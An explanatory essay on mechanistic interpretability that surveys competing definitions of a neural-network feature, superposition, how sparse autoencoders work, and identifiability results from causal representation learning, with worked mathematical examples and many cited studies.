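# What it means for a neural network to represent a feature, and what sparse autoencoders recover

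## Directions, superposition and how a sparse autoencoder works

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers commonly explain a network in terms of features, which are properties such as "this text is in French" that leave a recognisable trace in the network's internal states. To find features, they often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small additional network that learns to rebuild those internal states from a few active units out of a very large set. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review of the field, describes the family of methods that includes SAEs as the most popular of its kind. It also lists what counts as a feature among the field's most significant open questions.

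Some researchers take a feature to be a regularity in the data. Others take it to be a variable of the process that produced the data, or a variable the trained network computes with. A fourth position is that a feature is a description someone chooses for a purpose, and that no further fact settles whether it is the right one. What a sparse autoencoder finds when it works well depends on which position is correct. All four start from the same picture of what happens inside a layer.

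### Activations and directions

A language model processes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which is often several hundred or several thousand numbers long. An activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

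In many layers, each entry of an activation is the output of a single artificial neuron. Reading these entries one at a time works badly in language models, because most neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look at directions in the activation space, which can span many neurons.

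According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + … = Σ aᵢfᵢ

Here x is the activation, fᵢ is the direction for feature i, and aᵢ is a number that is zero when the feature is absent. According to the formula, the contributions of features that occur together add up, and a stronger presence of a feature moves the activation further in the same direction. The features themselves need not be simple. Recognising French or sarcasm may take many layers of non-linear processing, and only the last step, from the feature to its representation in the activation, has to be linear. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), whose work made the hypothesis popular, thought in *Toy Models of Superposition* that there was good reason to expect linear representation, because most of the arithmetic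 in a neural network consists of linear maps. A neuron in the next layer can also pick up a linearly represented feature in a single step, by weighting its inputs along the right direction.

The result of testing the linear representation hypothesis depends a good deal on how the tester defines the feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, studied by Neel Nanda and colleagues, that had learned the board game Othello from records of play. Nanda's group fitted linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a chosen property off the activations. Probes trained to tell black stones from white ones were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, but accuracy rose to 99 per cent when the probes had to tell "my" stones from "your" stones, labels that change with the player. Someone who had stopped after the first attempt could easily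 have concluded that the model stores the board non-linearly.

The strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent every feature they use as a direction, faces counterexamples. Lee and colleagues list days of the week, which some language models place on a circle, and token positions in a recurrent network, which lie on concentric shells. Not everyone accepts the circles as evidence. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) presents results in which such circles emerge when a network compresses ordinary one-dimensional features whose occurrences are correlated. The weak form, that some features are directions, has plenty of support, but almost nothing could refute it, because a defender can always reply that the claim did not cover the failed case. Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to name a model, a place in it, a feature and a set of inputs. This requirement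 seems right, and it matters particularly for sparse autoencoders, because their design assumes the sum above for a whole layer at once and for features that nobody has named.

### Superposition

The sum can include any number of features. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, so if there are more than n features, some of their directions must overlap. Superposition is when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, using directions that overlap slightly.

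The smallest interesting case is three features in a plane, represented by arrows of length one at 120 degrees to each other. Elhage and colleagues saw this arrangement emerge in small trained networks, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through it. We read a feature back from an activation by taking the activation's dot product with that feature's arrow, which measures how far the activation points in that direction. Each arrow has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1/2 with either of the others. The last column of the table shows what remains after a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

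| Features present, each at strength 1 | Readout along f₁, f₂, f₃ | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ only | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| f₁ and f₂ | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| all three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the interference in the other two readouts is negative, so the threshold removes it completely. Two dimensions can therefore hold three features without error if only one occurs at a time. When two features are present, each lowers the other's readout, and both come out at half their true strength. Doubling the outputs would not help, since a feature that occurs alone would then come out at 2 instead of 1. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and the activation is the same as for an empty input, so nobody can distinguish the two inputs from it.

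The accuracy of the readout therefore depends on how often features occur together. Suppose that each of the three features is present independently with probability p. At p = 1/2, the readout is wrong on half of all inputs. At p = 0.01, inputs with a single feature outnumber inputs with a pair by 99 to 1, and the readout is wrong on about three inputs in ten thousand. Sparsity matters because rare features seldom occur together, so they can share space with few errors.

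Elhage and colleagues showed that training produces such arrangements by itself. They gave a small network five artificial features of unequal importance and only two dimensions to store them in, with a ReLU at the output, and trained it to reproduce its input. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, as a pentagon. Their analysis explains the pattern as a balance between two terms in the training loss: representing more features lowers the loss, and overlaps between their directions raise it. Without a ReLU, every overlap raises the loss, and storing more features than there are dimensions never gives a net reduction. With a ReLU, a negative overlap adds nothing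 to the loss as long as only one feature is present at a time, and a small negative bias can push slight positive overlaps below zero as well.

Three directions in a plane cannot all overlap by less than 1/2, but larger spaces allow much smaller overlaps. For 1,536 directions in 768 dimensions, the general lower bound that Shi and colleagues give for the worst overlap is less than 0.03, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. The interference from all the features present on one input still adds up, so even a large layer depends on having few of them active at a time. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of their toy results would carry over to real networks.

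### The sparse autoencoder

If a layer stores its features in superposition, recovering them requires working out their directions and strengths together, from the activations alone. There are more unknown strengths than numbers in the activation, but sparsity makes recovery possible. Mathematicians have known for decades, from work on compressed sensing, that a long list of numbers can often be recovered from a few measurements if most of the list is zero. In the 1990s, vision researchers used related methods, called sparse coding, to break images into parts.

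In an interim report published in 2022, soon after *Toy Models of Superposition*, Lee Sharkey and colleagues tried a very simple version of this method on artificial activations whose directions they had chosen. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues applied it to language models in 2023. Lee and colleagues mention an early find from the small open model Pythia-70M, a unit that responds to words beginning with "w". In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues published the study that made the method widely known. They collected 8 billion activations from a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 units on them.

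Each unit of a sparse autoencoder is called a latent. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the standard form of the computation for one activation, which follows with the letters changed to match those above.

The encoder comes first. It subtracts a constant vector from the activation, takes the dot product of what is left with one learned direction per latent, and adds a learned offset for each latent. A threshold then sets most of the results to zero:

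z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

The entries of z are the values of the latents, and a latent fires when its entry is above zero. Next, the decoder multiplies each value by a second learned direction, which also belongs to that latent, and adds everything up:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the decoder directions, and together they make up the dictionary, whose width is the number of latents. The second equation has the same shape as the linear representation hypothesis. Latent values stand where the strengths aᵢ stood, and decoder directions stand in the place of the fᵢ. Training adjusts the weights of the autoencoder to make a loss small over a great many activations, while the network under study stays as it is:

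L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(z)

The reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖² measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original, and S(z) is a penalty that grows as more latents fire, or fire more strongly. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction loss. Many versions add another term to discourage dead latents, which stop firing altogether during training. Training uses no labels, so a researcher decides afterwards what a latent stands for, usually by looking at the texts on which it fires.

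Some methods can recover features more powerfully than a sparse autoencoder's simple encoder. Shi and colleagues report that for a single linear map to recover every combination of features, the layer's width must grow almost with the square of the number of features present at once. They also report that methods that search for the sparsest solution can succeed with a width that grows roughly in proportion to that number. Bricken and colleagues still preferred the simple encoder, because it can handle very large datasets and because they worried that a stronger method might find features that the network itself cannot access. A sparse autoencoder is built much like a layer of the network, so it should have a similar ability to recover features. This argument is sensible, but it assumes that the features worth finding are those the network can access.

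The versions in use differ mainly in how they keep z sparse. The original L1 version penalises the sum of the latent values, which also shrinks every value below its proper size. If a latent overlaps with no other and its correct value is a, it settles at a − λ/2. TopK needs no penalty, because it keeps the k largest latent values for each activation and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK applies the same rule across a whole batch of activations, so k is an average and a complicated token can have more active latents than a simple one. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, leaves values above it unchanged, and penalises the number of active latents. A Matryoshka autoencoder orders its latents and adds up the losses of several nested parts of the dictionary. The earliest latents must then produce a passable reconstruction by themselves, and they tend to represent the most common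 and general concepts.

Two numbers summarise how a trained autoencoder performs. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (variance of x)

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction. Allowing more active latents usually improves reconstruction, so comparisons between autoencoders normally hold L0 fixed.

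Good values of explained variance and L0 do not guarantee that the latents match the features, as the plane with three arrows shows. An autoencoder with three latents, whose encoder and decoder directions are f₁, f₂ and f₃ and whose biases are all zero, rebuilds single features exactly but returns the activation for a pair at half its length. A wider autoencoder could add three latents with the opposite directions −f₁, −f₂ and −f₃, and let each of the six fire only when its dot product with the activation exceeds 1/2, with an output of twice the excess. When f₁ and f₂ occur together, their sum is exactly −f₃, so the latent for −f₃ fires at strength 1 and the other five are silent. If features are always either absent or present at strength 1, this autoencoder rebuilds every possible input without error and with at most one latent active. Its explained variance is 1 and its L0 is below 1,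 yet the data came from three features and half of the latents stand for pairs. Sharkey and colleagues call this tendency to give combinations of features their own latents composition, and list it among several signs that sparser decompositions are not always easier to interpret.

### Latents, features and three grades of representation

A latent is a part of the autoencoder that anyone can inspect, and it may or may not correspond to a feature, so it helps to use separate words for the two. Bricken and colleagues, like many others at the time, used "feature" for both, but more recent papers often use "latent" for the units because "feature" had come to mean too many things.

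Elhage and colleagues, who popularized the linear picture, did not have a settled definition of a feature either. They considered calling any function of the input a feature, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". They also considered limiting the word to properties that people understand, but that would exclude anything a protein-folding network discovered before its users did. They tentatively chose properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this definition was slightly circular.

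The word "represent" is as unclear as "feature". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) draws on philosophy, neuroscience and computer science to distinguish three grades of the claim that a network represents something. Information is *carried* when an internal state depends statistically on the thing in question. The signal that leaves the retina carries the identity of the object in view, because a system with enough processing power could extract it. Information is *usable* when it is also in a format that later stages could read, which researchers often test with a linear probe. Object identity becomes usable only further along the visual system. Information is *used* when it affects what happens downstream. Neuroscientists say that area MT of a monkey's brain represents the direction of motion partly because interfering with that area changes the monkey's judgements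 of direction.

Baker and colleagues distinguish levels, and argue that a later level is neither more correct than an earlier one nor always contained in it. For example, biologists have known for decades that a certain part of the frog's brain makes it snap at prey, but they still dispute what that part represents and in what format.

Whether a stored feature is usable depends on how it is read out. Shi and colleagues describe two features stored along a single line, in opposite directions. If both are rare, a threshold readout recovers them almost perfectly, while the best linear readout never explains more than half of the variance of either. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes the corresponding distinction for language models, where activations can be linear in their features even if a linear probe cannot read those features back.

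A sparse autoencoder is trained only on activations, so an accurate reconstruction shows that the latents together hold most of the information the layer carries. Because the encoder is a linear map with a threshold, a later layer could in principle compute a latent's value for itself, which makes the latent a fair candidate for usable information. The loss provides no evidence about whether the network uses it. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because a latent's effects on the model's output had played no part in training and could therefore serve later as an independent check.

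### A latent for Wikipedia citations

Stefan Heimersheim, a contributor to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a thought experiment on which the four views differ. In his post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, he imagines a language model trained on The Pile, a large public collection of text, with Wikipedia removed. Someone then runs the trained model on other texts, including Wikipedia, and trains a sparse autoencoder on the activations. Heimersheim expects the autoencoder to learn Wikipedia-related latents, such as one that fires on the site's citation syntax.

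His expectation is plausible, though he describes no experiment, and a real one would need careful filtering because copies of Wikipedia articles are all over the web. The model was never trained on a Wikipedia page, but it has presumably learned something about square brackets, numbers, dates and sober prose, and its responses to these often occur together on Wikipedia pages. A latent for a frequent combination lowers the loss, just as the latents for pairs did in the plane.

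Whether the model has a "Wikipedia citation" feature depends on the definition of a feature. If features are regularities in the data, it does, because the citation pattern is a real regularity of the text and the activations encode it. If features are variables of the generating process, it does only if the latent tracks a real cause of the text, here Wikipedia editors' citation conventions, and the activations distinguish this cause from other possible ones. Heimersheim, who wants features to be a property of the trained weights and calls them model-features, answers no, because the concept was absent from training and the model therefore has no direction dedicated to it. If features depend on the purpose of a description, it is a feature for detecting Wikipedia text in the model's input, but quite possibly not for explaining how the model arrives at its next word.

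## The view that features are regularities in the data

On one view, a feature is a pattern in the data, which a network may or may not learn. A latent that fires on Wikipedia citations would, on this view, correctly identify a pattern in the text, whatever the model was trained on. Machine learning researchers developed a precise version of this idea while studying a weakness of image classifiers, several years before sparse autoencoders became popular for language models.

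### Features as functions of the input

An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that classifiers make these errors because they respond to real patterns in the images, including patterns that people cannot see. Earlier work tended to treat the errors as aberrations caused by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or by chance fluctuations in the training data.

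To state this exactly, they needed a definition of a feature that does not mention a network. They define a feature as any function g that assigns a number to every input. In a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful if

E[y · g(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E is the average over inputs x and labels y drawn from the data distribution, and g has mean zero and variance one. Suppose half of a collection of pictures show dogs (+1) and half show cats (−1), and g is +1 on half of the pictures and −1 on the rest. If g agrees with the label on 90 per cent of them, the average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If it agrees on only half, the average is zero and the feature is useless.

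The formula defines usefulness in terms of a function, data and an average, without referring to a classifier. A pattern in medical scans that predicts a disease would have been useful in this sense before anyone built a neural network, and would remain so even if every network failed to learn it. Ilyas and colleagues use a separate symbol for the features that a particular classifier has learned, which are only some of all features.

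Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They chose a target class for each photograph, altered the picture imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and relabelled it as that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks almost entirely mislabelled. They then trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It was right 63.3 per cent of the time when they had chosen the targets at random, and 43.7 per cent when they had given every picture of a given class the same wrong target. Guessing would give about 10 per cent, and normal training gave 95.3 per cent.

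The 43.7 per cent result is more informative because the visible content of the pictures in that version was consistently paired with the wrong class, so learning from it could only have lowered the score. The new classifier must have learned from the faint patterns that the alterations introduced, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs, or they would not have helped in the test. This is good evidence that data contain predictive regularities that nobody has described.

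However, the definition does not determine which regularities count as single features. For example, if furriness and the presence of a tail are uncorrelated features, each useful to degree 0.5, then their sum, rescaled to a variance of one, is useful to degree (0.5 + 0.5)/√2, or about 0.71. The sum therefore counts as more useful than either feature alone. The definition also requires a label, and most text has none. The data view therefore needs a way to divide unlabelled data into parts, and vision researchers had found one in the 1990s.

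### Edges from photographs

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wrote a small patch of an image as a sum of patterns:

I = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + a₃φ₃ + …

This has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis, with the pixels of the patch in place of the activation. Their algorithm learned the patterns φᵢ by balancing reconstruction error against sparseness, as a sparse autoencoder does. They ran it with 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenery in the American northwest. The patterns started out random, but after about 400,000 patches most looked like short edges, each at one position, angle and scale. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to very similar shapes, which is why the result became famous.

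Olshausen and Field applied their algorithm directly to photographs, with no trained network involved, so the edges it found came from the images and the requirement of sparseness. They also had evidence that sparseness alone does not produce edges. When they gave the algorithm artificial images made of isolated pixels, it returned isolated pixels, and when the images were made of gratings, it returned gratings.

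They also tried principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the perpendicular directions in which data vary most. Its components did not resemble edges, and they looked the same when computed from noise with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as a photograph. The method uses only pairwise correlations between pixels, which cannot capture the regularity that edges form.

On this view, a sparse autoencoder applied to a language model is the same procedure applied to a different kind of data. But principal components and edges are both real properties of the photographs, so the view also needs a reason to prefer one list to the other. Olshausen and Field preferred the sparse list because they conjectured that any natural image consists of a few elements out of a large stock. Using the method means assuming the same about the data. This is plausible for photographs and also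 for text, since any one sentence is about very little of what can be written about.

### A language model as an instrument for reading text

Pixels are numbers, so a computer can add image patterns together directly. Words must first be converted into vectors whose directions carry meaning, and a language model is currently the best way to do this. On the data view, the model is therefore an instrument for studying text. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which looks for the verbal habits that distinguish machine-written text, traces the comparison between models and microscopes to Chris Olah in 2015.

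Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that sparse autoencoders are best at finding concepts that the researcher has not specified in advance. The method has done poorly on tasks where the concept is already chosen. In one large evaluation with 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players, classifiers that used latents did no better than classifiers that used the model's activations directly. Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising, because an imperfect reconstruction of an activation holds less information than the activation itself. The method has done better on tasks where the researcher is looking for the concept, such as finding out which properties of a headline predict clicks. The concept found may be a familiar one, such as surprise, but the researcher did not know beforehand that it predicts clicks.

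Peng and colleagues also argue that once a latent has suggested a concept, a researcher can label the texts for that concept and ignore the activations. A latent that fires on only half of the relevant headlines would make a poor detector, but it can still suggest a hypothesis, which the researcher can then test on the headlines. The result of that test doesn't depend on whether the network "has" the concept. Peng and colleagues are defending a use of the method, not a theory of features. They also count explaining a language model's outputs among the method's good uses, and labels on texts would not be enough for that.

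Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, had already turned the idea into a procedure. They trained an autoencoder on vectors that each summarise a text, selected the latents that best predicted a target such as clicks, and had a language model describe what each selected latent responds to. They report that, on real datasets, the procedure produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the methods they compared it with, and used a tenth to a hundredth of the computing power of recent methods based on language models.

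Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, say explicitly that they are interpreting data. They run documents from any source through Llama 3.3 70B, which they call the reader model, and record the highest value that each of about 65,000 latents reaches in each document. To test the method, they mixed ten generated texts containing odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, into 990 texts from The Pile. Pairs of latents that fired together revealed the planted combinations. A language model given the same texts and asked for correlations found the combinations only for some orderings of the texts.

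They then compared Grok-4's answers with those of nine other leading models of the time on 1,000 chat prompts. Based on the latents, Grok-4 seemed to point out and clarify ambiguities in a question more often than the other models. Using a separate language model to judge the answers, they measured a gap of 20 percentage points. Finding such differences with language models alone cost two to eight times as much.

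Jiang and colleagues also studied a sample of 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune a model called Tulu-3. Latents for mathematics, lists and LaTeX in the prompts tended to occur with latents for hope in the responses. When they looked at the examples, they found mathematical answers containing the phrase "I hope it is correct". They then gave Tulu-3 new prompts and found that it had learned to use the phrase, even for some programming questions that had several parts and a named character. A similar model without this fine-tuning never did. A regularity found in the data using one network thus predicted the behaviour of another, as one would hope if the regularity belongs to the data.

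But what a sparse autoencoder shows about a text depends on its training data, its size and the reader model. Jiang and colleagues found that searching documents by their latents worked best on texts like the chat logs used to train the autoencoder. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer a reason in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They prove, under the linear representation hypothesis and some further assumptions, that a dictionary of limited size recovers the features most prevalent in its training data, and that larger dictionaries add rarer ones. A small dictionary trained on chat would then miss much of what is common in biology abstracts, for example. No dictionary can show a property of the text that the reader model has discarded before the layer where the dictionary is applied.

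### How co-occurrence arranges directions

If activations largely reflect the data, the statistics of the data should also affect the angles between feature directions. In the simplest picture of superposition, features occur independently and any overlap between their directions is a source of error. Elhage and colleagues noticed that correlated features behave differently and sometimes merge into one. Lucas Prieto and colleagues later examined this effect with realistic correlations in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of 1.6 million Wikipedia passages, then trained a small autoencoder to compress each record into far fewer dimensions and reconstruct it.

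If aᵢ is 1 when word i is present and 0 otherwise, and fᵢ is its direction, the network's estimate of aᵢ is

âᵢ = ReLU(‖fᵢ‖² aᵢ + Σ (fᵢ·fⱼ) aⱼ + bᵢ), where the sum runs over all other words j

The sum is the interference, which is noise when the words are independent. But "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passage, so if their directions overlap, the presence of "December" helps the network recover "Christmas". The network could barely reconstruct the word "Beatles" when it appeared alone, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the test passages that contained it.

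The months of the year are the clearest evidence for the data view. January appears in passages with December and February more often than with August. When Prieto and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the word records, with no network involved, the twelve months fell on a circle. The directions their network learned for the months formed the same circle. The network's circle came from word counts, but someone who had studied only the network might have concluded that it had a concept of cyclical time.

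The arrangement also depends on capacity and training. With 200 dimensions, the directions clustered by meaning, and with 800 the clusters were weaker. They returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Weight decay favours sharing because giving each of d words its own direction of length one requires a total squared length of d, while projecting all the words onto a shared space of m dimensions requires only m.

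Some geometry does not come from co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the direction from one American city to another, using each pair of cities only once so that no two cities were correlated. The network still arranged the cities as a map, and removing the two directions that held the coordinates reduced its accuracy from 98 to 22 per cent. A supporter of the data view can answer that location is also a regularity in the data, since it predicts the correct answers, although it could equally be called a hidden cause of them. This reply works, but it makes the relevant regularity depend on the task as well as on the inputs.

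### Two networks trained on the same data

The main objection to the data view is that it does not distinguish between two networks trained on the same data. If features are regularities in the data, they are the same for both networks, yet one network may learn a regularity that the other does not. Describing what a particular network represents therefore requires a further fact about that network. A network with random weights is the extreme case, since it has learned nothing, although its activations still depend on the text.

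Ilyas and colleagues have evidence that such differences occur. They trained five kinds of network on the pictures with wrong-looking labels. Some became much more accurate on ordinary photographs than others, and these were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original classifier. The faint patterns were available to all five kinds of network, but some learned them better than others.

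For language models the evidence is less direct. In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) compared models from two families, Llama 2 and OLMo 2. The two base models with 13 billion parameters predict the same texts almost equally well on average, with perplexities of 8.77 and 8.76 per word. Tjuatja and Neubig report that models with such similar averages still differ in how well they predict particular kinds of formatting and grammatical constructions. However, the two families come from different developers with different training data, so the data may account for some of the differences.

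The reply is that training greatly limits how much networks can differ. In the framework of Ilyas and colleagues, a classifier uses any useful feature available, because each one lowers the loss. Predicting the next word of varied text is a far broader task than sorting pictures into ten classes, and almost any regularity in language helps with it somewhere, so two large models that predict well must have learned much the same things.

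This is persuasive for common regularities but weaker for rare ones, because the benefit of learning a regularity is proportional to how often it applies. One that doubles the probability of the correct word on one token in a hundred lowers the average loss by about 0.007. If it applies to one token in a million, the gain is 0.0000007, and a network with limited capacity can lower its loss more by using its weights for other regularities. Tjuatja and Neubig found that larger models were better at predicting archaic spelling and dialect, as one would expect if networks learn rare regularities last.

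The reply also covers only one direction, from the data to the network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which appear to be blind spots of one particular set of weights. An account of features as regularities in the data cannot include these bugs, even though they affect what the network does.

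Training a network to predict does not determine how it stores what it learns. The network can use several regularities that usually occur together without having a separate direction for their combination.

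## The view that features are variables of the process that produced the data

Some researchers take features to be the causes of regularities in data. A text contains certain words because its writer was angry, describing a football match, or translating from German. A reader cannot directly observe the writer's mood, subject or source language. On this view, such a hidden variable is a feature if the network's activations vary with it, and a latent is correct if its value tracks the variable.

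The idea comes from causal representation learning. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) defines this field as the discovery of high-level causal variables from low-level observations. In most work on causes, researchers start with a list of variables, such as smoking and lung cancer, and study how they are connected. In causal representation learning, they start with only pixels or words and have to find the variables as well.

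### Hidden causes and correlations

Hidden variables z = (z₁, z₂, …) produce data x through an unknown process g, and a network f turns the data into an activation y:

x = g(z), y = f(x)

In this field's notation, x is the data instead of the activation, and z is the list of hidden variables instead of the latent values. A feature is one coordinate of z. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) assumes that a small number of hidden variables lies behind a large number of measurements, as when the positions of a few objects determine every pixel of a picture. Researchers who study language models usually expect more hidden variables than the activation has dimensions, the situation that leads to superposition.

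A hidden cause differs from a regularity because the same correlation can have different causes. Suppose that in a collection of product reviews, the ones that mention batteries tend to be angry. Weak batteries may have made the customers angry, or the person who assembled the collection may have taken the electronics reviews from a complaints forum and the book reviews from a fan club. If features are regularities, the link between batteries and anger is the same feature in both cases. If features are causes, the complaints forum is a hidden variable only in the second case. Better batteries would make the reviews calmer only if weak batteries had caused the anger. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a correlation between A and B can come from a direct effect or a common cause, and that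 an intervention can distinguish the two.

This view is attractive because features that track causes should still work when the data change. A latent that follows the customers' mood should still detect anger on another website, where one that follows the complaints forum would be a poor guide. The view also provides a standard of correctness that the data view lacked. Furriness, tails and their rescaled sum were all useful features of the pet photographs, but they cannot all be coordinates of z.

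### Why activations alone do not fix the variables

A method can meet this standard only if the evidence distinguishes the true variables from all the alternatives. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) defines a method as identifiable if, with enough data, it provably recovers the true variables up to harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling. Without this property, two training runs can produce different variables that fit the data equally well.

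The linear representation hypothesis makes the problem easier, but it doesn't solve it. In the present notation, the hypothesis is that y = Az, where each column of the matrix A is the direction of one hidden variable. For any invertible matrix M,

y = Az = (AM)(M⁻¹z)

The matrix AM is another set of directions, and M⁻¹z is another set of variables. Together they give the same activations as A and z, so no amount of data about y can show which set produced them.

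Suppose there are two hidden variables. Let z₁ be how positive a text is and z₂ how much it is about sport, and call their directions a₁ and a₂. Take

M = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], with inverse M⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [0, 1]]

The new variables are z₁ − z₂ and z₂, and the new directions are a₁ and a₁ + a₂. If a text has z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 2, the new variables are 1 and 2. The activation is the same, since 1·a₁ + 2·(a₁ + a₂) = 3a₁ + 2a₂.

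The new variable for sport has the same value as the old one on every text, so a researcher who looked only at when it is active would find nothing wrong with it. But its direction now mixes sport with positive sentiment, so adding it to an activation to make the model write about sport would also make the text more positive. Joshi and colleagues' main practical worry is this unintended effect on other properties.

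Sparsity can determine the choice. The table gives the values for three kinds of text. Each variable is either absent or present at strength 1.

| Text | Original variables z₁, z₂ | Mixed variables z₁ − z₂, z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| positive, not about sport | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| neutral, about sport | 0, 1 | −1, 1 |
| positive, about sport | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

If 45 per cent of texts are positive and not about sport, 45 per cent are neutral and about sport, and 10 per cent are positive and about sport, the original variables have on average 1.10 non-zero values per text and the mixed variables 1.45, so a preference for sparse descriptions selects the original variables. If instead 10 per cent are neutral and about sport and 45 per cent are positive and about sport, as might well happen when the sport texts are match reports from a fan site, the two averages are swapped and the same preference selects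 the mixed variables.

The result is more favourable to the original variables if their strengths vary continuously. Then z₁ and z₂ are almost never exactly equal, so the mixed variables are both non-zero on nearly every positive text about sport. The original variables need fewer non-zero values on average as long as some texts about sport are neutral, even if very few are. If only one variable is ever active at a time, the activations lie on two lines through the origin, along a₁ and a₂, and only a dictionary with those two directions can rebuild every activation from a single latent.

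### Impossibility and uniqueness

Researchers were looking for conditions that make hidden variables identifiable long before sparse autoencoders existed. According to the review *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023), statisticians have known since at least the 1950s that linear mixtures of Gaussian variables are not identifiable. Two independent Gaussian variables with the same spread form a round cloud of points, which looks the same after any rotation. Independent component analysis (ICA) can identify variables that are independent and not Gaussian, because their cloud has corners or ridges that show where the axes are. Engineers have used ICA to separate mixed signals.

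The original form of ICA requires linear mixing. If the mixing can be any smooth, invertible function, independence is no longer enough to identify the causes. Suppose we have the heights and weights of a large group of people, and we replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. This percentile is independent of height, because at every height it is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Height and this percentile could therefore be taken for the two independent causes of the data, but so could weight and each person's height percentile among people of the same weight.

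Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved the general result in 1999. *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) summarises it as showing that the non-linear problem has infinitely many solutions with no trivial relation to each other. Later work restored identifiability by adding assumptions. Many of these use the order of events in time, but *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that assumptions about the mixing process alone can be enough.

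*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that any set of two or more independent variables with a density can be scrambled in infinitely many ways so that every new variable depends on every old one, while the overall distribution stays the same. A method that uses only the data, including a neural network, therefore cannot distinguish the original variables from the scrambled ones. The theorem applies to independent variables, though Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent ones.

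They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they could not pick out the good models without knowing the true variables. They did not call the task hopeless, since real data may have structure that researchers can exploit with a well-chosen assumption. A researcher who relies on such an assumption should therefore state it.

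A sparse autoencoder relies on two assumptions. One is that y = Az, which means that the network has already undone any non-linearity in the process g. The other is sparsity, which has to rule out the remaining mixtures M. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, showed when sparsity is enough to do this. Suppose there are m directions and at most k variables are active in any example. Two different combinations of at most k variables must never produce the same activation (the spark condition), and there must be enough examples of every possible set of k variables. Any dictionary of m directions that reconstructs all the examples exactly, with at most k active latents each, must then contain the original directions, up to order and scale.

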